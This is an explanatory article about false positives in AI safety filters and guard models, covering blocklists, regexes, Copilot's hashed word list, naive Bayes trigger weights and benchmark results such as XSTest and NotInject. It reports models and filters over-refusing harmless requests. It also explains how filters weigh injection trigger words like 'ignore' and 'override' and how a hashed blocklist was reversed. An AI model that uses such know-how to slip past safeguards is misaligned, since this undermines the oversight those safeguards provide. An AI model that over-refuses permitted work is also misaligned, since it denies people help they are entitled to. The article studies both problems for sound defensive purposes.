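# False positives in AI safety filters set off by wording and formatting

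## What a safety filter does and what counts as a false positive

A safety filter reads the text going into or out of a language model and decides whether to let it pass. Companies that sell access to models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT use filters mainly to stop requests for harmful help, for instance with malware or dangerous laboratory methods, and to stop prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that someone places in a model's input to make it follow a person other than its rightful user or developer. Some filters are little more than lists of forbidden strings. Others are guard models, which are trained models separate from the model they protect.

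Every filter lets some harmful text through and treats some harmless text as harmful. The second mistake is called a false positive. Many false positives occur because a filter reacts to surface features of the text, such as a word, a symbol, its layout or its position, while the harm in a request depends largely on what the writer intends to do with the answer.

### One request, from keyboard to answer

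Suppose a developer types "How do I kill a Python process that won't stop?" into a coding assistant and attaches a log file. Python is a programming language, and killing a process means ending a running program. The question is harmless, but a safety filter might mistake the word "kill" for a reference to violence.

The service first combines the developer's sentence with the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the assistant), the earlier turns of the conversation, the log file, and any results from web search or other tools. A filter may check all of this input. On Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, the checks extend to memory, connected services, search results and files. Content that the user never typed can therefore set off a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable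 5*. If one line of the log resembles an attack, the developer may get a refusal to a question about Python, with little indication that the log caused it.

Software then converts the files to plain text and splits everything into tokens, the short chunks (whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks) that a language model processes. Depending on where it runs in this process, a filter may receive the raw characters, the converted text or the tokens, which can differ from one another.

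NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five things that NeMo Guardrails, a software library for building filters, can check: the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, calls to outside tools, and the model's answer. Checks on input and output are the most common. Microsoft, for example, runs both the prompt and the model's answer through a set of classification models on its Azure service.

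An input filter checks the question before there is an answer, so it has to estimate where the question might lead. An output filter checks the answer, in some designs without seeing the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company stopped checking the two separately because an answer that looks innocent alone can look harmful beside the question that produced it. Presumably, an answer can also look harmful alone but innocent beside its question. For example, "Kill the parent first, then the children" is ordinary advice about computer processes, but it looks violent without the question.

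Anthropic's newer design adds a small probe that screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. When the probe flags an exchange, the system passes it to a stronger classifier instead of refusing it outright. If the classifier clears the exchange, the probe's false positive has only used some extra computing time, and the user never learns of it.

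Filters respond to flagged text in different ways. The simplest is to block the request. On Google's Gemini API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model), a blocked request fails with an error and returns no content, according to Google's *Safety settings*. A filter can also cut off an answer halfway, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text. Other measures are milder. An input check can mask sensitive data or rephrase the text before the model receives it, as NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes. Anthropic sometimes adds instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Microsoft offers an "annotate" mode for some of its filters, which records that a filter flagged the text but lets it through.

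Companies now also use a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Fable 5 sends many flagged requests to one of Anthropic's Opus models and notifies the user. OpenAI similarly rerouted suspicious traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2 in early 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the monitors may occasionally flag legitimate work or work unrelated to security. If a Fable user has turned off the fallback, a flagged message pauses the conversation. On Anthropic's hosted service for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), a refusal ends the turn and the session goes idle. This matters more than it would in a chat because the agent may be running unattended.

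### Three kinds of refusal

Whatever stopped the request, the developer's experience is much the same: no answer. Three quite different mechanisms can be responsible.

A fixed rule fires when the input matches an entry on a list or a set pattern. The Gemini API has an error code, "blocklist", for inputs blocked this way, and Anthropic compares hashes (short digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. A guard model assesses the text and gives it a score or a label, which the service acts on. Anthropic's guard models are versions of Claude that the company has either fine-tuned or instructed to look for particular violations. The main model may also decline a request because it was trained to refuse certain kinds. No filter is involved in that case, even if the complaint that reaches the help desk is identical.

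A developer can sometimes tell the cases apart from the form of the reply. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the Claude API returns a normal response marked "refusal" when a classifier intervenes, an error when input fails a validation check, and ordinary text when the model itself refuses. A company that looks for false positives only in its error rate will miss classifier refusals on Claude, because they register as successful requests, but it would notice a block on Gemini at once.

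Much of the research on wrongful refusals concerns the model's own behaviour. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. The models tested are now out of date, so these percentages don't describe current ones, but the comparison shows how much a model's refusals can change when only its system prompt changes. A separate filter might not respond to such a change at all. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes its filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, and the model receives no feedback when a filter blocks its answer.

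A model can also partly refuse a request, which a filter that can only pass or block text cannot do. When asked about good ways of killing time at the airport, Llama 2 first declined to suggest anything harmful or illegal and then listed pleasant ways to pass the time.

A model's refusal and a filter's block leave the user with different options. A refusal is part of the conversation, so a developer can reply "I mean a computer program", and the model may well reconsider. A filter is outside the conversation, so the developer can't reply to it, but its block applies only to that text. On the Claude API, refusals continue until the developer removes or rephrases the offending turn or clears the history, and sending the same request to the same model again usually fails. Added context can help with a guard model, because a guard model reads the context too. For its older Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic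 advised people to rephrase, explain their legitimate purpose, or switch to another model. An explanation makes no difference to a fixed rule if the listed string is still there.

### Counting the errors

The standard way to describe a filter's mistakes is a two-by-two table. An invented example has 1,000 requests, 100 harmful and 900 harmless.

| | Filter flags the request | Filter lets it pass | Total |
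|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 90 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless request | 18 (false positives) | 882 (correctly passed) | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Three measures come out of it:

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter flags: 18 out of 900, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
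- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are in fact harmful: 90 out of 108, or about 83%.

The denominators of these figures are easy to confuse. On the same day, the same filter can wrongly flag two per cent of harmless requests and be wrong in seventeen per cent of its flags. The first figure is the false-positive rate, which matters to someone with an honest question. The employee who reviews flagged requests is more affected by precision, the share of flags that are correct, which also depends on how rare harmful requests are in the traffic.

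Most guard models produce a score, and the service acts when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the operator of the invented filter raises the threshold so that only 70 of the harmful requests and 9 of the harmless ones are flagged. The false-positive rate halves to 1%, but recall drops from 90% to 70%. Setting the threshold therefore means choosing which error to tolerate. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* states that the company tunes moderation in Playground, its web page for trying out models, to minimise missed harm and accepts that some safe outputs will be flagged by mistake.

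Google's documentation contains an example that is funnier than it was probably meant to be. The sample program instructs Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. It sets the filters to their strictest level. In the sample output the harassment filter blocks the answer, with a probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31, both of which fall in Google's "medium" band. Had the programmer chosen to block only "high" scores, the same answer would have passed. Google defines harassment as abuse that targets another individual, and the universe is not one, so if the answer kept to its brief this was a false positive by Google's own definition. (Google leaves these adjustable filters off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models. Its protections against the gravest material, such as content that endangers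 children, stay on.)

A probability score measures how likely text is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though many readers would think the second sentence more severe. Raising the threshold on a filter that uses only probability therefore does not reliably let minor cases through while still blocking severe ones.

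### The same words, a different purpose

Using the table requires knowing which row each request belongs in, which is often easy to tell. For example, *XSTest* contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person", where the object of the verb shows which request is harmful. A filter that blocks both gives too much weight to "kill". Röttger and colleagues attributed such mistakes in the models they tested to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words, and training can give a guard model the same weakness. A filter can avoid this mistake by interpreting the whole phrase, since the text contains everything needed to tell the two requests apart.

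OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request. A programmer who wants to repair the code would write exactly this, and so would an intruder who has obtained the code and wants to break into the system that runs it. The word "my" doesn't prove that the writer owns the code. Because the two requests are identical, even a perfect reader would have to treat them alike. Whether harm follows depends on facts about the writer that the text may not contain. This seems to me the central difficulty of the subject, and it is a different problem from the one with the Python process.

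In OpenAI's rules for security work, those facts are the user's intent and authorisation. OpenAI forbids dual-use activity, which serves attackers and defenders equally, when someone does it with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. A filter cannot determine either from a prompt, so OpenAI asks people who do such work to verify their identity. The same problem arises well outside security. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* lists police analysts who review threats, healthcare providers who process notes from crisis interventions, and platforms that moderate users' reports. All of them handle alarming text for good reasons, and AWS acknowledges that the safeguards cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need.

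Test sets mostly avoid this difficulty. Röttger and colleagues made their safe prompts clearly safe because the results would be meaningless otherwise. A good score on such prompts shows that a filter or model can handle misleading words. It shows much less about how it handles requests whose purpose is unclear, which are common in real traffic.

A developer may block all such requests even though it believes most of the people making them are innocent. The blocked requests that are very likely harmless form a safety margin, which the developer accepts so that fewer harmful requests get through. Anthropic calls the safeguards on Fable 5 "intentionally broad" and says they catch a large fraction of dual-use biology questions, so it does not recommend the model for professional biology research. If a toxicologist's routine question falls back to Opus, that is a false positive, because the request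 was harmless. But the filter worked as its designers intended, and improving its reading of the question would not by itself change the outcome.

### Blocks that follow from the policy

Some disputed blocks are correct applications of a rule that people object to. For example, Claude's classifiers can refuse a request under a category called "frontier_llm", which covers help with developing competing AI models. Anthropic restricts such help under its commercial terms, and many people objected to its first version of the restriction in June 2026. But if a request does ask for such help, blocking it is not a false positive, even if the customer thinks the restriction is unfair. Anthropic says that benign machine-learning work can also trigger this category. Those blocks are false positives, though from the outside they look the same as the correct ones.

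Errors are easier to recognise when no plausible policy forbids the topic. In the week of Fable 5's release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*; shortly afterwards, Fable answered the same question normally. An Azure customer's unverified complaint, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, concerns a French sentence about whether a chatbot should address people formally or informally. The filter reportedly labelled it medium-severity sexual content.

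Whether a flag is a mistake depends on the policy in force. A description of a stabbing might break the rules of a homework helper for children but be acceptable on a service for crime writers. OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard guard models take a written policy along with the text and label the text under that policy. AWS therefore tells customers with a blocked request to check whether the provider's policy permits their use before they do any engineering work on the filter.

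Labelling a text correctly is hard even for a model that has been given the policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once and earned credit for a text only if they labelled it correctly under every policy. The larger model did so for 46.3% of the texts, and OpenAI's stronger internal model for 52.2%. These figures don't measure how often either model would block a harmless request, because a single wrong label was enough to lose credit, and that label could be a miss or a false positive.

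## Fixed word lists, patterns and reserved strings

The oldest kind of filter uses a fixed rule that checks whether a text contains certain characters and acts if it does. It has no score or threshold and doesn't judge what the text means. Most of its false positives occur because someone has to choose those characters in advance, without knowing which sentences they will appear in.

### How a rule finds a match

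Suppose the operator of a chat service puts the word "arson" on a blocklist to stop people asking for help with arson. The crudest way to apply the list is substring matching, in which the program looks for those five letters in a row anywhere in a message. Because it ignores where words begin and end, it finds "arson" in the surname Pearson.

Whole-word matching first cuts the message into words at the spaces and punctuation marks, then compares each word with the list. Pearson now passes. So does "arsonist", which is a different word, and the operator has to list it separately to catch it. (Chinese puts no spaces between words, so there the program needs some other way of finding them.)

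A regular expression is a compact notation for a whole family of strings. The operator might write this one:

`\barson(ists?)?\b|\bset( \w+){1,3} on fire\b`

Each `\b` stands for the edge of a word. The first half matches "arson", "arsonist" and "arsonists", because the question marks make the endings optional. The vertical bar means "or". The second half matches "set", then any one to three words, then "on fire", as in "set the school on fire".

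Here are the three versions of the rule applied to four harmless sentences:

| Sentence | Substring | Whole word | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Pearson will see you at nine. | fires | passes | passes |
| Does my home insurance cover arson? | fires | fires | fires |
| The arsonist in the novel is never caught. | fires | passes | fires |
| Her guitar solo set the whole room on fire. | passes | passes | fires |

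Every "fires" in the table is a false positive. The regular expression took the most care to write, yet it makes as many mistakes as the substring search. Its added phrases cover more ways of describing the crime, but each also has innocent uses. The insurance question sets off all three versions because it contains the word "arson", so refining the matching won't help as long as that word stays on the list. A request for advice on burning down a neighbour's barn would pass all three.

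An operator can also store the list in hashed form, keeping only a number for each listed word, so a person who opens the file cannot read the list. When a message arrives, the program splits it into words, computes each word's number and looks for it in the list. The decisions are the same as with whole-word matching, except in the rare case where two words share a number.

Some filters replace a word instead of blocking the message, which makes the mistake visible to readers. A program that changes "ass" to "butt" wherever those letters appear turns "classic" into "clbuttic". Language Log's *More clbuttic idiocy from lexical censors on the web* cites a newspaper's count of 3,810 Google results for "clbuttic", 5,120 for "consbreastution" and 1,450 for "Buttociated Press". The linguist writing there thought that anyone paid to write filtering software should be able to tell "ass" inside a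 longer word from "ass" as a separate word. Matching only the separate word would leave "classic" unchanged, but it would still replace "ass" in a sentence about a donkey.

### AOL, breast cancer and Scunthorpe

The internet provider AOL had problems with both ambiguous words and accidental substrings within about half a year. In 1995 it was screening "dirty words" from its public bulletin boards and chat groups, and it banned "breast". According to *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995), an item in the American Civil Liberties Union's newsletter, AOL agreed to reverse the ban after several days of online protests by breast cancer patients. Better matching could not have helped the patients, because their messages contained the banned word itself.

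The second case gave this family of errors its name, the Scunthorpe problem. In 1996 Doug Blackie, who lived in the English town of Scunthorpe, could not register with AOL because its software scanned the registration fields for offensive strings, and the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. Vice's *Life on the internet is hard when your last name is Butts* recounts the case from the RISKS Digest, a long-running forum popular with system administrators.

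Local reporting supports the story of AOL's block on the name Scunthorpe, which ABC News' *Dr. Libshitz Can't Get an E-Mail Address* introduces with "legend has it". The *Scunthorpe Evening Telegraph* asked AOL about the block, and Tedium (2016) quotes the spokeswoman's reply from an online copy of the article: "We have renamed the town in order not to cause offense." AOL's first fix therefore changed the town's name and left the blocking rule in place. Customer support told one confused user that, for signing in, he now lived in Sconthope. The spokeswoman said technicians in Britain and America were working to remove the block on the real name.

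Similar cases have kept appearing. Language Log's *Taboo toponymy* quotes an employee of Nipissing University in Canada who could not enter the university's domain name on some websites. In 2008 the free wireless service in the New Zealand town of Whakatāne blocked searches for the town's name, because the filter worked partly by sound and the first syllable resembled an English swear word. The town solved this with an allow list, a set of terms the filter lets through. Allow lists work well for place names, which are few and rarely change, but less well for a word like "breast", whose harmless and unwanted uses are spelled the same.

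### The hashed list in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, came with a hashed list of 1,170 words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found the list in 2021 and began recovering the words. It was meant to stop Copilot from responding to or producing offensive terms, according to NYU's *Banned*, but it also contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called the approach "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries seemed meant more to avoid embarrassment than to shield users from offensive text.

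The hash function is short enough to follow by hand. Dolan-Gavitt (2021) reproduces it in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*. The calculation starts from 352,960,512. For each letter of the word, it multiplies the running total by 33, combines the result with the letter's character code by "exclusive or" (an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit), and keeps the last 32 bits. In the base-16 notation programmers use, "xxx" comes out as 4db3af78 and "xxy" as 4db3af79. Changing the last letter never affects more than the last two digits, which makes the hash easier to reverse.

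A second program, which Dolan-Gavitt published under his online name moyix, used a graphics card to search all of the roughly 3.7 quadrillion strings of eleven lower-case letters for those that produce a given hash. A commenter soon reported a cleverer method that took about a minute on an ordinary processor. Both methods return many matches, because a 32-bit hash has only about 4.3 billion possible values and so each value is shared by about 850,000 eleven-letter strings on average. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and a person still has to recognise the real word.

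If the function spreads words evenly, a random harmless word has roughly a 1 in 3.7 million chance of sharing a number with one of the 1,170 entries on Copilot's list. So when the list blocked an ordinary word, somebody had almost certainly put that word there.

Programmers noticed the effect without always knowing the cause. In an undated GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users complained that Copilot stopped completing code containing "gender" or "sex". One user in the fashion industry wrote that classifications such as age and gender were integral to the software there and entirely apolitical. Another wrote that Copilot shut down on most of the files concerned, not just on the line containing the word. This fits Salva's explanation in *How GitHub Copilot handles data* that the prompt can include the rest of the open file and related files. One column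 name could therefore presumably stop suggestions elsewhere in the same file or in related ones.

*GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?* describes a small test by a developer working in R. He had a table of Canadian cities and asked Copilot to help write one function for each column. Copilot completed the functions for population, median age, median income and university education. It stalled on the percentages of immigrants and transgender people, each time at the points where it would have had to write the word itself. To check whether these topics were simply rarer in Copilot's training data, he added a column for the percentage of data scientists, which no Canadian census records, and Copilot completed that function without trouble. This is good evidence that particular words mattered, but it doesn't show whether a list, a trained filter or the model was responsible, and the developer said he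 could not be sure.

It is unclear what became of the list. Salva describes tests for toxic language, including hate speech, sexual content and violence, but not how they work. The July 2026 version of GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions is no more specific about its "content filters", and programmers whose completions stop today still have no list to consult.

### The names ChatGPT could not write

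In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that it could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text and showed an error message, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. The chat then ended, and the user had to open a new one (Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*). A 404 Media reporter got the same error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley (*Not Just 'David Mayer'*).

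OpenAI never described the mechanism. An answer that starts normally and vanishes when a certain name comes up suggests a fixed rule that checks the output as it appears on the screen. A model that had learned to avoid the subject would more likely have written a refusal.

The reason for blocking a name is easier to guess in some cases than in others. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was one of the people whose names were blocked. In 2023 ChatGPT was telling people that he had been found guilty in a bribery case involving a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. Hood had worked at the subsidiary, but according to his lawyers he was the person who reported the bribes. Fortune (2023) covered his complaint as a possible landmark in defamation law. Blocking a name is a quick remedy when a model keeps inventing crimes for a real person. But a history of legal action can't have been the only criterion,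 because according to another report in the AI Incident Database, the name of Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, caused no error.

OpenAI said of "David Mayer" that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". The company linked the flag to privacy protection, according to a third report in the AI Incident Database. Such a rule has a weakness that AOL's did not, because it is meant to identify one person but matches only letters, and many people are called David Mayer. Blocking the name to protect one of them makes ChatGPT useless for questions about the others and for any document that mentions one.

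By 3 December, a week after the first posts on Reddit, OpenAI had removed the block on Mayer. Other blocks remained, including those on Turley, Zittrain and David Faber, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. OpenAI would not comment on individual cases, so it is hard to say whether the remaining blocks were false positives or a policy that worked as intended.

### Strings that must always fire

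A few strings exist only to set off filters. The best known is the EICAR test file, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research. It consists of 68 printable characters, which old DOS computers run as a harmless program that prints a line identifying itself as a test. Makers of antivirus software have agreed to treat it as if it were a virus. Email has an equivalent called GTUBE, the Generic Test for Unsolicited Bulk Email, which is also 68 characters long. The open-source spam filter SpamAssassin gives any message containing it 1,000 points, and its default threshold for spam is 5.

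Strictly speaking, every one of these alarms is a false positive, since the text is harmless. Developers need them because when an ordinary message goes through, the filter may have judged it correctly or may not be switched on. Testing with a real virus could infect the machine, and real spam might not score high enough to be flagged. A string with an agreed result lets a developer check the whole chain, from the scan to the warning on the administrator's screen, and repeat the check after every update. Developers who use language models need similar tests, and Anthropic publishes a string that makes Claude's API return a refusal. A successful test shows that the filter is running and connected, but not how many real viruses, spam messages or harmful requests it would catch.

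The two older standards differ in where the test string must appear, which affects false positives. The EICAR string counts only at the very start of a file of at most 128 characters, with nothing after it except blank characters. A manual that quotes the string on page 12 should therefore pass a scanner that follows the definition. GTUBE works anywhere in the body of a message, so if an administrator quotes it in an email explaining it to a colleague, the email may never arrive.

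### When a fixed rule is the right tool

Despite this record, services still use fixed rules, partly because they need so little computation that a large service can check every message. Copilot's hash function needs one multiplication and one comparison of bits per letter, whereas a guard model has to run a neural network over the whole text.

Fixed rules are also consistent, which people often aren't. The ACLU's newsletter describes an AOL employee who went through a gay video store's catalogue by hand and marked titles for removal. The employee rejected "Bedroom Eyes" but allowed "Bedroom Lies". When asked for the guidelines, the manager said there were no written standards. A word list might have been just as restrictive, but it would have treated "bedroom" the same way in both titles, and the store's owner could have worked out what to change.

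An operator who can read a list can test it before use by checking what it would have blocked in last week's messages. With a single search, AOL could have seen how often "breast" appeared in messages about cancer. Deleting a bad entry corrects that error without changing any other decision. OpenAI took about a week to fix the "David Mayer" error, and probably spent much of that time finding out that there was a problem. Only whoever holds the list has these advantages. Copilot's users could neither inspect nor remove the hashed entries, and those who got false positives were left to swap theories on a forum.

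The failure to account for context is harder to fix because it comes from the method itself. *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* examines WordFilter, a ready-made list for programs that generate text, and finds that it includes both words that have no place in polite conversation and words that offend only in certain settings. The filter treats them all as equally unacceptable. According to the article, offence comes from the whole utterance rather than any one part, so a list will also miss insults made entirely of permitted words. Adding entries to catch more of these insults also flags more innocent sentences, as happened with the guitar solo in the arson example.

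Fixed rules work best when the string itself is what needs to be blocked. Copilot has an optional filter for suggestions that duplicate public code. According to Salva, it removes the spaces from any suggestion longer than about 150 characters and compares it with an index of the public code on GitHub. About 1% of suggestions match. Customers turn the filter on to avoid copied code, and a long exact match is close to a definition of copied code, so the writer's intent hardly matters. GitHub's documentation still listed the feature in July 2026. Copilot also cuts off responses that contain email addresses, IP addresses or passwords written into the code. Patterns suit these strings too, but they are less exact. A simple pattern for an IP address, four numbers separated by dots, also matches a version number such as 10.4.2.1.

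Word lists are still used with language models. Google's "blocklist" error is one sign of this, and Amazon and Microsoft let companies that use their hosted models add their own forbidden words. Adding a word takes seconds, so it is easy to do without much thought. Windows Central's *Microsoft accidentally kicked off a Copilot revolt by banning the word “Microslop”* reported that Microsoft's official Copilot community on Discord blocked that nickname in 2026. Members responded with variant spellings and a flood of other material. The word was soon allowed again, but the server was still in chaos.

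In October 2026, the games publisher Chaosium announced that it would rename Shub-Niggurath, a god from the Cthulhu stories, to Shub-Gorath in its future products. It said a main reason was that automatic filters kept detecting a racial slur inside the old name.

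## Trained classifiers and the words they treat as evidence

A developer builds a trained classifier from texts that people have labelled "attack" or "harmless", not from a handwritten word list. A training program adjusts the classifier until its scores agree with the labels. Unlike a blocklist, the classifier can then weigh one word against the rest of the sentence. It often still ends up with something like a word list, because attacks share a vocabulary. For example, people who attempt prompt injection write "ignore" and "override" much more often than ordinary users do. Researchers call a word a trigger if its presence makes a filter more likely to act.

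### How a word becomes evidence

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in naive Bayes, the method behind many early spam filters, which learns only from word counts. It works with odds, meaning the probability that a text is an attack divided by the probability that it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, finding a word in the text multiplies the odds by a ratio: the share of attacks that contain the word over the share of harmless texts that contain it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

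new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(share of attacks with the word ÷ share of harmless texts with the word)

The last term is the word's weight. It is zero if the word is equally common in attacks and harmless texts, positive if the word is more common in attacks, and negative if the word is more common in harmless texts.

In an invented example, a developer asks, "How do I make Git ignore the log folder and override the global settings?" (Git is a program that tracks changes to code.) The filter starts at log-odds of −4, or a 1.8% chance of an attack. In its training data, "ignore" appeared in 60% of attacks and 5% of harmless texts, so its weight is ln(12), or about 2.5. "Override" appeared in 30% of attacks and 4% of harmless texts, so its weight is ln(7.5), or about 2.0. To keep the sum short, every other word has a weight of zero.

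| Evidence so far | Log-odds | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| "ignore" adds 2.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| "override" adds 2.0 | 0.5 | 62% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags the question. Either word alone would have left it well below the threshold.

If the frequencies are right for the live traffic and the two words appear independently of each other, 62 of every 100 messages that contain both are attacks. Even with a correct calculation, the filter also flags the other 38, which are harmless, because the words are its only evidence.

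The frequencies often don't match the messages a filter receives, because they come from whatever harmless text its builders happened to collect. On a programming service, "override" might appear in 15% of harmless messages instead of 4%. Its weight would then be 0.7, and the developer's question would score about 31% and pass. But a filter trained on general chat keeps the old weight when it is installed in a coding assistant.

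The method is called naive because it treats words as independent. In the example, it assumes that 5% of 4%, or 0.2%, of harmless texts contain both words. But the words appear together in software manuals, so the true share might be 1%. If 18% of attacks contain both, as the independence assumption implies, the correct probability that a text with both words is an attack is about 25%. The filter's estimate is higher because it in effect counts overlapping evidence twice.

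### The same habit inside a neural network

A guard model converts tokens into long lists of numbers rather than storing one weight per word. Its layers then mix in information from the surrounding text, so "ignore" can have a different effect in "ignore the log folder" than in an attack. A final step combines the resulting numbers into a score. The model can learn to distinguish the two uses, but whether it does depends on its training examples.

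If nearly every training text containing "ignore" is an attack, a classifier can label nearly all of those texts correctly by detecting the word alone. Only harmless texts that resemble attacks would expose the mistake, and most training sets contain few of them. A surface feature that a classifier relies on in this way is called a shortcut.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state formally that a classifier comes to rely on a surface feature when that feature carries much more information about the label than the writer's intent does. Taken literally, this cannot happen in a correctly labelled dataset, because the intent determines the label. The explanation in their appendix is more convincing. Training favours signals that are easy to detect, and a word is much easier to detect than a writer's intent.

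Shortcuts are hard to find in a neural network because it has no list of word weights to inspect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) looks for them in a classifier of malicious prompts built on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into separate features, ranked the features by their weight in the classifier, and checked which held up when one dataset was left out of training. Of the 50 features with the most weight, 28% were shortcuts. One of them separated attacks from harmless prompts well but retained only 3% when a particular dataset was left out, so it had mostly picked up a peculiarity of that dataset. On Google's larger Gemma-3-27B, the share of shortcuts was 44%, so using a bigger model may not solve the problem.

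Some of these shortcuts reflect which dataset a prompt came from rather than individual words. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the features 96.6% of the time. Several of the datasets contain prompts of only one class, and these contributed most of the shortcuts. If a dataset consists entirely of attacks, a filter can detect them by their resemblance to the dataset, but it will also flag harmless prompts written in the same style.

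In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) fed guard models prompts from XSTest, the 2023 test of exaggerated refusal, a tenth at a time and recorded the estimated probability of harm after each step. In WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, the estimate often jumped from low to almost certain when a single suspicious phrase appeared. In a request about credit cards, the words "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving them within the sentence could reverse it.

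A sudden jump can be justified, since some phrases are decisive and half of a sentence can look worse than the whole. But the test shows how much a verdict can depend on a few words.

### Harmless sentences full of triggers

NotInject is a set of harmless sentences that contain words typical of prompt injections. It tests for over-defense, a prompt-injection filter's tendency to flag harmless text that resembles an attack. *InjecGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced NotInject, describes how the researchers built it. They compared known injections with ordinary user inputs and listed the words that were much more frequent in the injections. They then removed words that had got onto the list by accident and had language models write everyday sentences around the rest.

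The first step is close to the calculation in the Git example. NotInject is built from words that a naive Bayes filter would give a large positive weight, so it tests filters where the shortcut should be strongest. Its sentences are split into three groups of 113 by whether they contain one, two or three trigger words. None of the sentences is an attack, so a filter that lets everything through gets a perfect score, and scores mean little without a separate figure for recall.

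Li and colleagues ran five prompt-injection guard models on the group with three triggers and, for comparison, on an ordinary set of nearly 4,000 harmless texts from two other sources. They also deleted the triggers from the NotInject sentences and ran the models again. The table shows the share of harmless texts that each model flagged.

| Guard model | Ordinary harmless texts | NotInject, three triggers | Same sentences, triggers deleted |
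|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper's abstract reports that "inserting a single trigger token" increases false refusals by up to 50%. That matches the 49-point difference between Lakera Guard's first two figures, but it describes the test poorly. The sentences contain three triggers, and they are different sentences from the ordinary set, so they may also differ in topic, length and style. Lakera published PINT, the benchmark that supplied most of the ordinary texts, so its guard model may suit those texts unusually well.

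Deleting the trigger words is a cleaner test than comparing NotInject with ordinary texts, because the rest of each sentence stays the same. Deletion removes 30 points of the 40-point gap between the two sets for ProtectAI's model, but only about 11 of 49 for Lakera Guard, so most of Lakera Guard's gap must come from something other than the listed words. Prompt Guard 2 goes from 13 flagged sentences to 2, a lower rate than on ordinary text. It looks the least sensitive of the three when NotInject is compared with ordinary texts, but nearly all of its mistakes on the NotInject sentences depended on the triggers.

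The deletion barely changes the result for Deepset's model, which goes from 87.6% to 86.7%, a difference of one sentence out of 113. This stability doesn't show that the model can tell harmless text from attacks, since it already flags two thirds of ordinary text. Deepset and FMOPS both trained on the same small public dataset, and what their models learned from it leads them to flag most harmless sentences as attacks.

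Even the deletion test leaves some doubt, because removing three words may make a sentence ungrammatical, and that could raise or lower its score. The natural check is to replace each trigger with an unrelated technical word of similar length. Li and colleagues describe such controls and write that these did not raise refusals, but they don't include the results in any of their tables.

The study also tested language models that researchers had trained to resist injections without a separate filter. Each model had to answer yes or no when asked whether a text was an injection. Meta's Llama 3 wrongly answered yes for 7.1% of the NotInject sentences before this training, and for 12.4% or 15.9% afterwards, depending on the training method. For Mistral, a comparable model, the rate rose from 2.7% to 15.0% with one method and fell to zero with the other. So on this test, training against injections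 didn't always increase false positives. The increases are also far smaller than the 40 to 50 points stated in the paper's text for both trained models and guard models. In the paper's results, only ProtectAI's and Lakera's guard models show differences that large.

### Words that count only in company

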